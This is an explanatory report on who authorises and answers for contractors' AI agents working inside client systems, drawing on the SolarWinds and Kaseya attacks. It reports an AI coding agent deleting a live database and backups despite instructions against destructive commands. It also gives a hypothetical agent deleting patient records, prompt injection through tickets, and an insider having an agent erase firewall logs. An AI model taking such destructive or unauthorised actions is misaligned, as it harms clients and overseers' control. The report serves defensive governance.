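# Delegation chains when contractors' AI agents work inside client systems

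## Who takes part when a contractor's agent maintains a client's systems

A delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passes before a person or program acts on a computer system. When an employee restarts her own company's server, the chain is short because the company gave her permission directly. The chain grows when the company hires a contractor to maintain the server, and again when the contractor uses an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps and tools to carry them out. The agent may come from a vendor, the vendor may rent the model from a developer, and the server may be in another company's data centre. If the agent breaks something, each of these companies may have contributed to the damage and may hold part of the record of what happened.

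### What service firms do and the access they need

Laws and the trade press call these contractors managed service providers (MSPs); "service firm" is a plainer name. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes a joint advisory on them with British, Canadian and American agencies. The advisory defines MSPs as companies that deliver, operate or manage information technology for customers under contract. Their clients range from small businesses to operators of critical infrastructure. According to the advisory, many clients hire them to run and extend their networks without adding staff or building the skills in-house.

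Most of the work is routine. The firm installs security updates (patches), makes backups and tests that they restore, opens accounts for new staff and closes them when people leave, and responds to alerts about failed sign-ins, full disks or stalled servers. The contract determines how much of this the firm does. The advisory urges clients to write down who does what, including who detects intrusions and who responds to them.

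These services usually require a trusted network connection and privileged access, which in practice means administrator rights. Those rights are hard to limit to their intended purpose, because an account that can install a patch can often install other software, and one that can delete old backups can also delete ones the client still needs.

Firms commonly do this work through remote management software, which the NSA (2023), the American signals intelligence agency, describes as a standard tool of service firms and help desks. CISA (2023), the US civilian cyber defence agency, notes that the software gives a firm elevated permissions and lets it monitor many devices and networks at once. Attackers can exploit the same access, as they did on a large scale in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the Kaseya attack of 2021. In May 2024 an incident at a service firm gave hackers a way into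 the payroll of Britain's Ministry of Defence. The UK government says the incident put the personal data of around 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at high risk.

### The hospital's deleted volume

Suppose a hospital pays a service firm to maintain its servers. The firm has licensed an AI agent from a vendor to handle alerts at night, and the agent runs on a language model that a separate developer trained and operates. A cloud host provides the hospital's storage. One night, monitoring software reports that storage space is running out, and the agent signs in to the hospital's systems to free some up. It finds a storage volume (a virtual disk) that holds live patient records, mistakes it for a leftover copy and deletes it, which clears the alert.

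Something similar happened to the software company PocketOS in April 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at the cloud host Railway that contained the live database and its backups. The agent's instructions had forbidden destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

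PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's interface let one call erase a volume and its backups with no confirmation, and tokens with broad permissions let the agent move from staging into the live system. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. PocketOS had chosen its agent itself, but the hospital has a service firm between it and the agent and may not know which product the firm uses.

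### The parties and what each controls

The table gives a typical arrangement for the hospital. Contracts and product design can shift the details.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Client (the hospital) | The service firm's accounts on its systems, their permissions, and when access ends | Its own logs, which show an account signing in and a volume disappearing, but usually not the agent's instructions or working |
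| Service firm | Which clients and tasks the agent gets, which credentials it uses, and which steps need a person's approval | Alerts and tickets from all its clients, and as much of the agent's history as the vendor's product displays |
| Agent vendor | The software around the model: standing instructions, available tools, built-in checks and updates | Sessions that pass through its servers, possibly from many service firms |
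| Model developer | The model's training, versions and terms of use | The text that the agent sends to the model, if the developer also operates it |
| Cloud host | What a delete command does, whether it needs confirmation, and how long deleted data stays recoverable | Which credential made each call and when, but not the reason |

Research on agent permissions often assumes that fewer companies are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides authority into five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the systems they act on. In the paper, the operator is a single organization that configures the agent, selects its model and tools, sets policy and supplies credentials. At the hospital, three organizations share that job: the vendor selects the model, the service firm configures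 the agent and gives it credentials, and the hospital sets the limits on the firm's accounts. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others has barred the agent from deleting live volumes.

The model developer is the party a client is most likely to overlook, because it may have no account on the client's systems. It can still receive much of the client's data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop in which the agent repeatedly fetches material and passes it to the model as new context. For a disk-space alert, that material might include directory listings, log extracts and file names containing patients' names. A service firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids sending this text to the developer.

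The cloud host does not control what the agent chooses to do, but its settings can determine whether a mistaken deletion is permanent. After the PocketOS incident, the cloud host Railway broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours.

### Identity, permission and the record

When the agent signs in, the hospital's systems first authenticate it, which means establishing which account or program is calling. Authorization means deciding whether that caller may take a particular action, such as deleting a volume. Accountability means being able to show afterwards who acted and on whose authority.

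Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid credential but lack the delegated authority for a specific request. The hospital's storage system accepted the deletion because the service firm's account had the technical permission. The system had no means of checking whether the hospital had ever agreed to let the firm delete live volumes.

**Access tokens.** A program usually shows its permission with a digital credential called an access token. The token's scope is the actions and resources it permits. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* explains that its tokens carry details of the application and, if the application acts for a person, of that person. The receiving system uses these details to check the caller's privileges. The agent at the hospital might present a token that identifies the firm's maintenance program and permits changes to storage. Many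 tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Tokens are often short-lived, and *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, includes an example token that lasts one minute.

An **application identity** is an account that belongs to a program, which can sign in with no person present. In Microsoft's example of a permission to read all files, an application acting for a signed-in user can read only the files that user could open, whereas an application that holds the permission in its own right can read every file in the organization's cloud area. Automation and backup commonly use the second arrangement. An agent that runs at night is likely to use it too, because nobody at the hospital is signed in. In that case, no user's permissions limit what the agent can reach.

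A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service. In an example from Microsoft, Adatum builds a personnel application that two other companies, Contoso and Fabrikam, use. Each customer's administrator approves the application, which creates a local identity for the application in that customer's tenant with the permissions granted there. A service firm's maintenance program can work the same way, with one local identity at a hospital and another at a school. The hospital can remove its identity without affecting the school.

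An agent can act for a person through delegation or impersonation. Suppose a hospital administrator asks the agent to clear the disk, and the agent deletes a volume. Under delegation, as Jones and colleagues define it, the agent keeps its own identity and the token also names the administrator. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the administrator, so the storage system cannot tell the agent from her, and the log would record that she deleted the volume herself. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, guidance from the technology services company Infosys, accepts impersonation where an older system can read only one name, but recommends that companies refuse it for agents because it erases the identity of whatever acted.

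A **confused deputy** is a program that has broad permissions and is led to use them by someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to the compiler's own directory to save usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing file. Users could name any file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame, because the code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler held authority from both the user and the company, but had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

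*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical maintenance case. An organization gives a patching agent broad write access to its devices. An insider with no administrator role asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the organization loses evidence it might need later.

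### How an agent differs from a script and from a technician

Service firms automated their work long before they had agents. A script for a full disk might delete files older than thirty days from one temporary folder. Its author fixes the steps in advance, and the client can read them before the script runs. An agent receives a goal, such as freeing some space, and works out the steps during the task. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may act differently even when given seemingly identical prompts. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of later behavior for an agent than for a script.

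An agent can also reach its goal through steps nobody approved. In August 2026 an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step and the assistant could not undo it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

Outsiders can also influence a maintenance agent through the text it reads. A conventional clean-up script treats the words in a log file as data, but a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and may follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in the material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For instance, instructions hidden in an email can lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malicious software. A maintenance agent reads support tickets, file names and error messages, and people outside the service firm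 can write some of these. An outsider who plants instructions there doesn't need a password for the hospital's systems if the agent already has one.

Like an agent, a human technician chooses her own steps and can be fooled by a well-written email, but she works more slowly. According to TechSpot's headline, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which leaves a supervisor little time to object. A technician also works on only a few systems at a time, while a firm can run copies of one agent for many clients on the same night. If the agent's instructions describe leftover volumes badly, the copies can make the same mistake at every client before the first client reports it.

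Infosys notes that many identity systems still expect an employee who stays for years and, in each session, acts for one principal, the person or organization on whose authority an action takes place. An agent may exist for minutes and act for several principals within a single task.

The technician is also a legal person. She can sign a confidentiality agreement, explain her reasoning to an investigator and be sued. The AI agent has no legal personhood and cannot owe damages, so any liability must fall on a person or company in the chain. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it ordinarily means a person or company that acts for another.

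### Who allowed it, who can prove it and who pays

The hospital allowed the service firm to maintain its storage, but may never have considered whether maintenance included deleting volumes or whether software could decide to delete them. The firm may have relied on the vendor's built-in checks. Business of Tech, a trade publication for service firms, argued in May 2026 that when an agent acts under an identity the firm configured or governs, the firm becomes the "operator of record". This is a commentator's forecast of how clients will treat the firm, and it does not settle the firm's legal position.

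Proving who took part is harder than listing the parties because the records may be split among them. The cloud host's log may show only the firm's application identity, while the vendor holds the agent's instructions and the developer may hold the text sent to the model. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to the original human in a form that every system along the way can verify. NIST's planned project on agent identity will start with agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A contractor's agent fits neither category well because it comes from outside but the client has chosen to trust it. The project was still inviting comments in the autumn of 2026, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge.

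The hospital suffers the first losses, as it cancels appointments and its staff spend time rebuilding records. It has a contract with the service firm and perhaps with the cloud host, but probably none with the agent vendor or the model developer. Its most direct claim is therefore against the service firm, but their contract may cap the firm's liability at far less than the records were worth.

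## What the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 showed about trusted suppliers

The hospital in the earlier example depends on an agent vendor that it has probably never dealt with. Intruders exploited that kind of dependence in 2020, when they hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program from the software company SolarWinds that monitors and manages an organization's network. Administrators commonly gave Orion broad permissions so that it could see all the equipment it monitored, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020). Anyone who controlled Orion could therefore reach much of the network. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but Russia denied involvement.

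### From the build system to the clients

The intruders were inside SolarWinds by about January 2019, more than a year before clients received the malicious code. The company never established how they got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) lists three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, a guessed password, or a trick such as a phishing email. The intruders then used stolen credentials to study the company's email and its software development systems.

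Programmers write source code, and a build system turns it into the program that customers install. The intruders put a tool on the build system that inserted extra code while the system was assembling Orion. They didn't change the stored source code, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. They tested the method in October 2019. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, releases from 20 February 2020 contained a working backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it. The intruders removed the code from SolarWinds' systems in June, after clients had been downloading it for months.

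SolarWinds signed the tampered updates and posted them on its website, and clients' administrators installed them as usual. FireEye, the security company that discovered the tampering, described how the backdoor worked in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks. It then checked for security tools, stayed inactive if it found certain ones, and disguised its traffic as Orion's normal communication with SolarWinds. A client that tested the update on a spare machine for a week would probably have seen nothing unusual.

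Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and some news reports wrongly gave that as the number of organizations hacked. The figure includes customers who never installed the download and others who put it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Orion. The company had a reason to prefer a low number, but the White House count was similar, at nine federal agencies and around 100 businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds’ $26 Million Deal in Russian-Hack Suit Gets Final Nod* (2023).

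The gap between 18,000 and 100 reflects the intruders' choice more than the clients' defences. The backdoor's first lookups included the encoded name of the victim's network, which let its operators pick their targets. CISA also investigated intrusions, apparently by the same group, at organizations that did not use Orion, and found that in some cases the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts.

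### Why a valid signature did not help

To sign a program, a publisher computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and seals it with a private key. The client's computer recomputes the fingerprint and checks the seal against the publisher's public certificate. If the fingerprint matches and the seal is valid, the client knows that someone with the publisher's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

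A digital signature protects an update against tampering after it is signed. In December 2020, Reuters reported that a researcher had warned SolarWinds a year earlier that the password "solarwinds123" opened its update server, according to *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*, a case summary by BLB&G, the law firm that represented SolarWinds' shareholders. If an intruder had used that password to swap an update for an altered one, the signature would no longer have matched, and a computer that checked it would have raised a warning.

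The intruders altered the Orion update before SolarWinds signed it. The genuine signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the builder, but it did not show whether the build system had added anything to the programmers' code, so clients who checked the signature had no reason to refuse the update.

SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. To go undetected, an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. The comparison works because the same source code should produce equivalent programs in each environment. It would not catch malicious code in the source, since all three builds would contain it.

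### Forged sign-ins

The intruders entered a client's network through Orion, but much of the email and many of the files they wanted were in cloud services. Organizations often let staff sign in once, through the organization's identity server, and then use many such services. The identity server issues a signed statement naming the user, in a format called SAML, and each service accepts any statement with the right signature. Systems that accept credentials from the same issuer form a trust domain, which usually covers one company.

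The intruders used administrator rights on the local network to steal the certificate that signs these statements. Microsoft (2020) explained that they could then forge a sign-in as any existing user, including the most privileged ones. The email service checked the signature, found it correct and opened the mailbox without requiring the user's password or phone.

CISA described the forged credentials as unauthorized but valid, and their validity made them hard to detect. One clue was a lifetime of 24 hours, when most organizations used one hour. Another was a credential with no matching entry in the identity server's log. To find such a credential, an investigator has to compare the organization's records with the cloud service's.

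The intruders also added their own credentials to existing application identities, which let them collect data through those accounts while leaving little evidence. An intruder using the identity of the hospital's maintenance agent might look normal, since the agent usually works at night and accesses many systems.

### The resellers and service firms of 2021

In May 2021 the same group, which Microsoft calls Nobelium, began targeting contractors directly, including companies that resell cloud services and manage them for clients. By October, Microsoft (2021) had notified more than 140 resellers and service firms that they had been targeted, and believed the group had compromised as many as 14 of them. Microsoft also counted 22,868 attacks on 609 of its customers between 1 July and 19 October, with a success rate in the low single digits, but these figures cover all of the group's activity,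 not just its campaign against contractors.

In these attacks, the intruders stole credentials with familiar methods such as phishing and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), without exploiting a software flaw. A contractor's account was valuable because clients granted their service firms delegated administrative privileges, which let the firm's staff manage a client's tenant as if they were the client's own administrators.

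The grant also gave the firm standing access, which is permission that stays valid when no task is under way. Microsoft found that often neither the client nor the firm checked whether the firm still needed the rights or removed them when the work ended. A client could therefore remain exposed through a contractor it no longer used. Microsoft had only recently let clients see these sign-ins in their own logs, and it was still piloting narrower permissions.

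In one intrusion, the group went through four providers to reach its final target. A client can review the security of the firm it hires, but reviewing that firm's suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, is much harder, and the client may not even know who they are.

The two campaigns call for different precautions. Comparing builds can expose a tampered update but not a stolen contractor account, because the contractor's software may be untampered. Removing unused rights would have blocked some of the routes used in the 2021 campaign, but it would not have stopped the backdoor in Orion, because clients were actively using Orion.

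### Discovery and the missing logs

FireEye found the tampered updates while investigating a breach of its own network, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, an interview with SolarWinds' chief executive. SolarWinds says it was warned on 12 December 2020. FireEye published its findings the next day, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected devices.

By then the spying had gone unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. The intruders had first entered SolarWinds almost two years earlier. SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer support cases that may have involved the backdoor. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds did not find the backdoor then either.

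Even when investigators knew what to look for, they often lacked the records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that evidence was limited because agencies had preserved different amounts of data. Officials told GAO of significant gaps in agencies' logs, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). Some of these records may never have existed. CISA noted that not every licence level of Microsoft's cloud office service logged ordinary access to a mailbox. An agency with a lower-level licence could have evidence that an intruder got in and still be unable to tell which messages the intruder had read.

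CISA told organizations rebuilding Orion to keep logs for at least 180 days, which would have been too short for this case. An agency that began investigating on 13 December 2020 with exactly 180 days of logs could have looked back only to mid-June. The tampered updates had been available since March, so the first weeks of many intrusions would have been missing.

In August 2021 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31, which set out what federal agencies had to log and how long they had to keep it. Most kinds of log had to stay in readily searchable storage for at least twelve months, long enough to have covered the Orion campaign. GAO (2023) found in December 2023 that some agencies still had not met the requirements. The agencies cited a lack of staff and technical problems with logging, among other difficulties. The memorandum did not apply to private clients such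 as hospitals.

### Who paid

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a security statement on SolarWinds' website.

Those claims never reached a trial. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025 they instead filed the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025). It ended the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct, and neither side paid the other's costs. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*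 (2025), the SEC described the decision as an exercise of its discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The 2024 ruling shows that a supplier's public statements about its security can support a fraud suit, but no court decided whether SolarWinds' statements were fraudulent.

In July 2023, a federal court in Texas approved a $26 million settlement for people who had bought SolarWinds stock between October 2018 and December 2020. Before legal fees, that was about 4% of the fall in the company's market value, which BLB&G put at more than $620 million. The terms included no admission of fault, and insurers approved the deal, SecurityWeek reported.

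Both cases concerned what SolarWinds had told investors, so a client that had spent months rebuilding its network got nothing from them unless it also owned SolarWinds shares. To recover its costs from SolarWinds, the client would have needed its own claim, for instance under its software contract.

### When the vendor updates an agent

The vendor of the hospital's maintenance agent can change the model, the standing instructions (often called the system prompt) or the tools. One change can reach every service firm that uses the product, and all their clients. The new version keeps the old one's credentials, so if the hospital gave the agent administrator rights in March, the April version has them too, although nobody at the hospital has looked at it.

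As with Orion, a signature or a secure connection to the vendor can show where an update came from but not whether it is safe. Limits on the agent's account are more useful because they apply whatever the new version tries to do. If the account cannot delete live volumes, a tampered or badly designed update cannot use it to delete them. A short trial may miss a problem that appears only later or under certain conditions, just as a week's test would have missed the Orion backdoor.

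The comparison is weaker for identifying who was affected. Orion's clients could search for a malicious file. CISA listed five affected versions and sorted networks by whether they had ever held the file and whether they showed signs of further intrusion. If the agent's model and instructions sit on the vendor's servers, an update may leave no file at the hospital. The hospital then depends on the vendor to record which model, instructions and tools were in use on a given night. However, central hosting lets the vendor withdraw a bad version everywhere at once, while each Orion client had to disconnect and repair its own servers.

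SolarWinds' method of comparing builds also covers less of an agent than of conventional software. It could confirm that separate environments produced the same build of the agent's conventional software, and a vendor could check that the model and instructions were the ones it had approved. But an approved agent can still behave in ways the vendor did not foresee.

Finally, the Orion backdoor was the work of a foreign intelligence service that spent more than a year inside SolarWinds, but a vendor could harm the hospital by adding one well-meant sentence to its agent's instructions. If that sentence told the agent to clear storage alerts more quickly, the agent might start deleting volumes that earlier versions had left alone. An investigator looking for an intruder would find no stolen credential or malicious code, and the update's signature would be valid.

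## How the Kaseya attack of 2021 reached clients through their service firms

Less than seven months after FireEye exposed the tampered Orion updates, criminals attacked hundreds of businesses in one afternoon without altering any supplier's product. They took over copies of Kaseya VSA, a program that service firms use to manage their clients' computers, and sent out ransomware through them. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

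### One console for many clients

VSA consists of a server with a web console, where the service firm works, and a small program that the firm installs on each client machine it manages. From the console, a technician can order many machines at once to install a patch or run a script. The installed program carries out the order with system-level privileges, which allow it to change almost anything on the machine. *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack* (Merry, 2021), written for the security company Sophos, explains that the machines perform whatever task the server requests. Kaseya calls the installed program an "agent", but it has no AI model and does not choose its own steps.

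Remote management software of this kind carries commands from one place to machines that belong to many organizations. The installed program cannot verify that anyone at the service firm meant to send a given command.

Some firms rented a VSA server that Kaseya hosted, and others ran one on their own premises. Client machines elsewhere had to connect to these servers, and many of the servers could be reached from the internet. Gevers (2021), in *Kaseya Case Update 2*, put the number at more than 2,200.

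### The attack of 2 July

The attack came on the Friday before the American Independence Day weekend, when many offices had few staff. According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, the attackers used flaws in VSA to bypass the sign-in check and run commands on the servers. They did not need a technician's password. *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case* (Sterk, 2022) traced the attack to a serious design flaw in how VSA's client software proved its identity to the server.

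The attackers then sent the ransomware out through VSA's normal function for distributing software. They disguised it as a Kaseya update, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Kaseya Virtual System Administrator (VSA) Ransomware Attack* (2021). On each machine, the fake update first waited for a period that varied between victims, about 94 minutes in the case Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) describes. It then tried to turn off Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and started the ransomware inside an old but genuine Microsoft program. The ransomware encrypted the machine's disk and any removable or network drives it could reach.

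At 4 p.m. Eastern time, Kaseya told customers to shut down their servers immediately, because one of the attackers' first steps was to cut off administrators' access (Kaseya, *Important Notice August 4th, 2021*, 2021). A service firm that had lost access could not use the console to cancel the task, so it had to switch the server off. Kaseya also shut down its hosted servers, although it found no evidence that the attackers had entered them. Gevers reported that within 48 hours fewer than 140 servers were still reachable from the internet. On 3 July Kaseya learned of only one new victim, a customer that had left its server running.

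Kaseya first estimated that the attackers had broken into the servers of fewer than 40 customers. By 5 July it had raised the figure to fewer than 60, many of them service firms, with fewer than 1,500 businesses affected downstream. ChannelE2E's *Kaseya Investigates Potential RMM Cyberattack* (2021) gives roughly 50 service firms and 800 to 1,500 businesses. Merry reported evidence of more than 70 firms but only a little over 350 organizations behind them. The counts may differ because Kaseya heard from its own customers and Sophos from users of its security products. The attackers, who had good reason to exaggerate, claimed to have infected more than a million devices.

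REvil, a criminal group, supplied the ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. REvil wanted $70 million for a tool that would unlock every victim's files. For most individual victims, the ransom in the note was $45,000, rising to $90,000 after a week. If 1,500 businesses had each paid $45,000, the total would have been $67.5 million, slightly less than REvil's price for the tool.

The best-known victim was Coop, a Swedish grocery chain, which closed nearly 800 shops because its tills could not take payments. Only five shops were unaffected, according to The Record's *Supermarket chain Coop closes 800 stores following Kaseya ransomware attack*. Coop said the attack had hit a tool for updating the tills remotely. BusinessLIVE's *Swedish chain closes 800 stores due to worldwide ransomware hit* (2021) reported that the Swedish news agency TT had identified a contractor, Visma Esscom,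 that used Kaseya's technology to manage servers and devices for Swedish businesses. The attack therefore reached Coop's tills through a command on a contractor's server.

### Why clients' antivirus programs looked away

Antivirus programs can mistake remote management software for malware, since both write new files to a machine and run them without asking the user. To prevent this, Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps* lists folders that a client's antivirus program must skip and programs it must trust. One of those folders is the working folder, where VSA puts files it is about to use.

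The attackers' task also put its files in a folder on Kaseya's list of antivirus exclusions. An antivirus program that followed the list would not have examined them, because the client had agreed in advance to trust anything placed there. The task ran with the privileges the client had given the installed program, and it used them to disable Defender, the client's own check on its supplier.

Some antivirus products still stopped the attack. Sophos reported that its product could recognize the ransomware, and that one of its features blocks mass encryption anywhere on a disk, regardless of which folders the client has excluded from scanning. Sophos sells that feature, but the approach is useful to any client, which can exempt a supplier's folder from file scanning and still monitor what the supplier's software does to the rest of the machine.

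Kaseya appears to have kept asking for the exclusions after the attack, because its undated list includes a FireEye security program that it began giving customers in July 2021. An AI agent's vendor may ask a hospital for a similar exemption, since an agent that writes a script and immediately runs it can look like an intruder. If the hospital exempts everything the agent starts, the exemption will also cover any script the agent writes in response to an instruction someone planted in a support ticket.

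### The warning in April

Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) had reported seven flaws in VSA to Kaseya on 6 April, including one of the two used in the July attack. Breedijk (2021), in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure*, explained that they told only the manufacturer because a secret shared with every owner of the product would probably leak, and even a vague description might show criminals where to look.

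Kaseya fixed four of the flaws in April and May. One of those flaws would have let REvil attack more efficiently, according to Sterk, so the quiet approach did prevent some harm. The flaw that the attackers later used took longer to fix. Kaseya fixed it on its hosted servers on 26 June (Oudshoorn, 2021, *DIVD-2021-00011*), but had not released the fix for servers on customers' premises when the attack came six days later. Those customers received the patch on 11 July, 96 days after DIVD's report.

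During the recovery, Kaseya said it was updating hosted servers first because it controlled everything about them. It still used that order in late 2025. Kaseya's *9.5.25 Feature Release* (2025), which included important security updates, was scheduled for hosted servers from 15 November and for other customers from 11 December. To know how long it may remain exposed, a client therefore has to ask whether its service firm uses a hosted server.

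### The withheld key and the conviction

The FBI got into REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files, but withheld it for almost three weeks. The bureau was planning an operation against the group and did not want to alert it, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*. Other agencies agreed to the delay, and a government assessment had found less harm than officials first feared. The leaders of a House committee asked the FBI to explain its actions, according to *Comer Seeks Answers on FBI's Handling of Widespread Ransomware Attack* (Office of James Comer, 2021).

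Kaseya received the decryption key on 21 July and said it had paid no ransom. By then the key was much less useful to some victims. JustTech, a Maryland service firm with about 120 affected clients, had already begun rebuilding all their systems, its owner said in MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key as Some MSPs Suffered Encryption* (2021).

Polish authorities arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian national, in October 2021. A U.S. indictment accused him of the Kaseya attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*. He pleaded guilty in 2022. In May 2024 a Texas court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution for his part in more than 2,500 attacks, according to the department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role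 in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. The restitution averages about $6,400 per attack, a seventh of the lowest ransom that most Kaseya victims faced.

### The arithmetic of one-to-many access

Attackers who take over the consoles of *n* service firms with an average of *m* clients each have to break in *n* times, but they reach *n* × *m* clients. Kaseya's upper figures of 60 customers and 1,500 businesses give an *m* of 25. The other counts put it between 5 and 30, though a single firm can have far more clients than the average, as JustTech did with 120.

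The attack could have been much larger. DIVD's *Case Kaseya* reports that its first scan found the consoles of more than 2,000 service firms on the internet. If each firm had 25 clients, those consoles would have given access to 50,000 businesses. The attackers used about 3% of the consoles. DIVD wrote of potentially millions of victims, which is plausible only if it was counting individual machines or people.

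A service firm employs only enough technicians for the few clients that have trouble on an ordinary day, so when all 120 need their systems rebuilt at once, most have to wait.

### From a hijacked console to a mistaken agent

The Kaseya attackers gained control of a legitimate command channel. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had changed VSA's code, so comparing builds would have revealed nothing. The SolarWinds intruders, by contrast, altered Orion itself. The Kaseya attackers also had no interest in hiding for long, since they had to reveal themselves to demand a ransom. Clients had already lost their files when they learned of the attack within hours.

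An AI agent that maintains many clients' systems is another such channel, and it can spread an honest mistake as easily as an attack. A badly worded instruction from one service firm applies to all *m* of its clients, and one from the agent's vendor applies to all *n* × *m* clients across the *n* service firms.

The VSA task was the same on every machine, but an agent may interpret one instruction differently at different clients. If a bad instruction led it to delete live data at one client in a hundred, a trial at a single client would almost certainly go well. Among 25 clients, the chance of at least one loss would be about 22% if the risks were independent, and among 1,500 the expected number of losses would be 15. Most clients would lose nothing, but the variation would make the cause harder to find. Kaseya could give its customers a tool that searched for the same few files everywhere,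 while an agent's mistakes might leave no common trace.

Several of the 2021 remedies would limit this kind of damage, though some address only outside attackers. Kaseya's *VSA On-Premises Hardening and Best Practice Guide* told firms to make the console reachable only from their own network or over a private connection to it. This helps keep intruders out but does not restrict an agent that the firm has already allowed onto its network.

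The same guide advised firms to restrict which functions, organizations and machines each account could access. If an agent uses a separate account for each client, a mistake made through one account can reach only that client. However, the console enforces these restrictions, and the 2021 attackers got past its sign-in check, so limits that the client's own systems enforce are safer. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) advised clients to confine a service firm's accounts to the systems it manages and to disable those accounts when they are not in use.

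Kaseya's July patch also required a master administrator, the most powerful kind of VSA user, to approve changes to scripts, and firms could no longer turn this check off, according to TheSecMaster's *Patch for VSA Supply Chain Attack* (2021). But VSA automatically approves scripts that a master administrator writes, as Kaseya's *Agent Procedures show as Pending Approval* explains. An AI agent with a master administrator account could therefore write a script and send it to every client before anyone else had read it. To prevent this, the firm would need to give the agent a less powerful account and have a person approve its scripts.

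Kaseya deleted all the jobs waiting on its hosted servers before restarting the servers, and gave customers who ran their own servers a tool to do the same. A firm that suspends a faulty agent should likewise look for tasks the agent has already scheduled, because they may run without it. Kaseya also disabled some of the connections that other companies' products used to control VSA, and acknowledged that this could break those products until their makers adapted them to a replacement. If an outside vendor's agent depends on such a connection, cutting it would stop the agent quickly but could also interrupt routine maintenance at every client.

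None of these measures makes a firm try a task on a few clients before sending it to the rest. According to Kaseya's *VSA 10*, the current version of VSA updates its own installed program on each machine at a random time within 36 hours. If someone noticed a fault and stopped the update after three hours, about one machine in twelve would have received it. But the random times apply within each tenant, so nearly every client of any size would have some faulty machines. A maintenance agent would do better to go client by client, because stopping early would leave most clients untouched.

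CISA's advice to keep backups disconnected from the network helps guard against both attacks and mistakes, since neither an intruder nor an agent can remotely delete a disconnected copy. The backups that PocketOS's agent deleted were not disconnected.

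## How contractor access was tightened between 2021 and 2024

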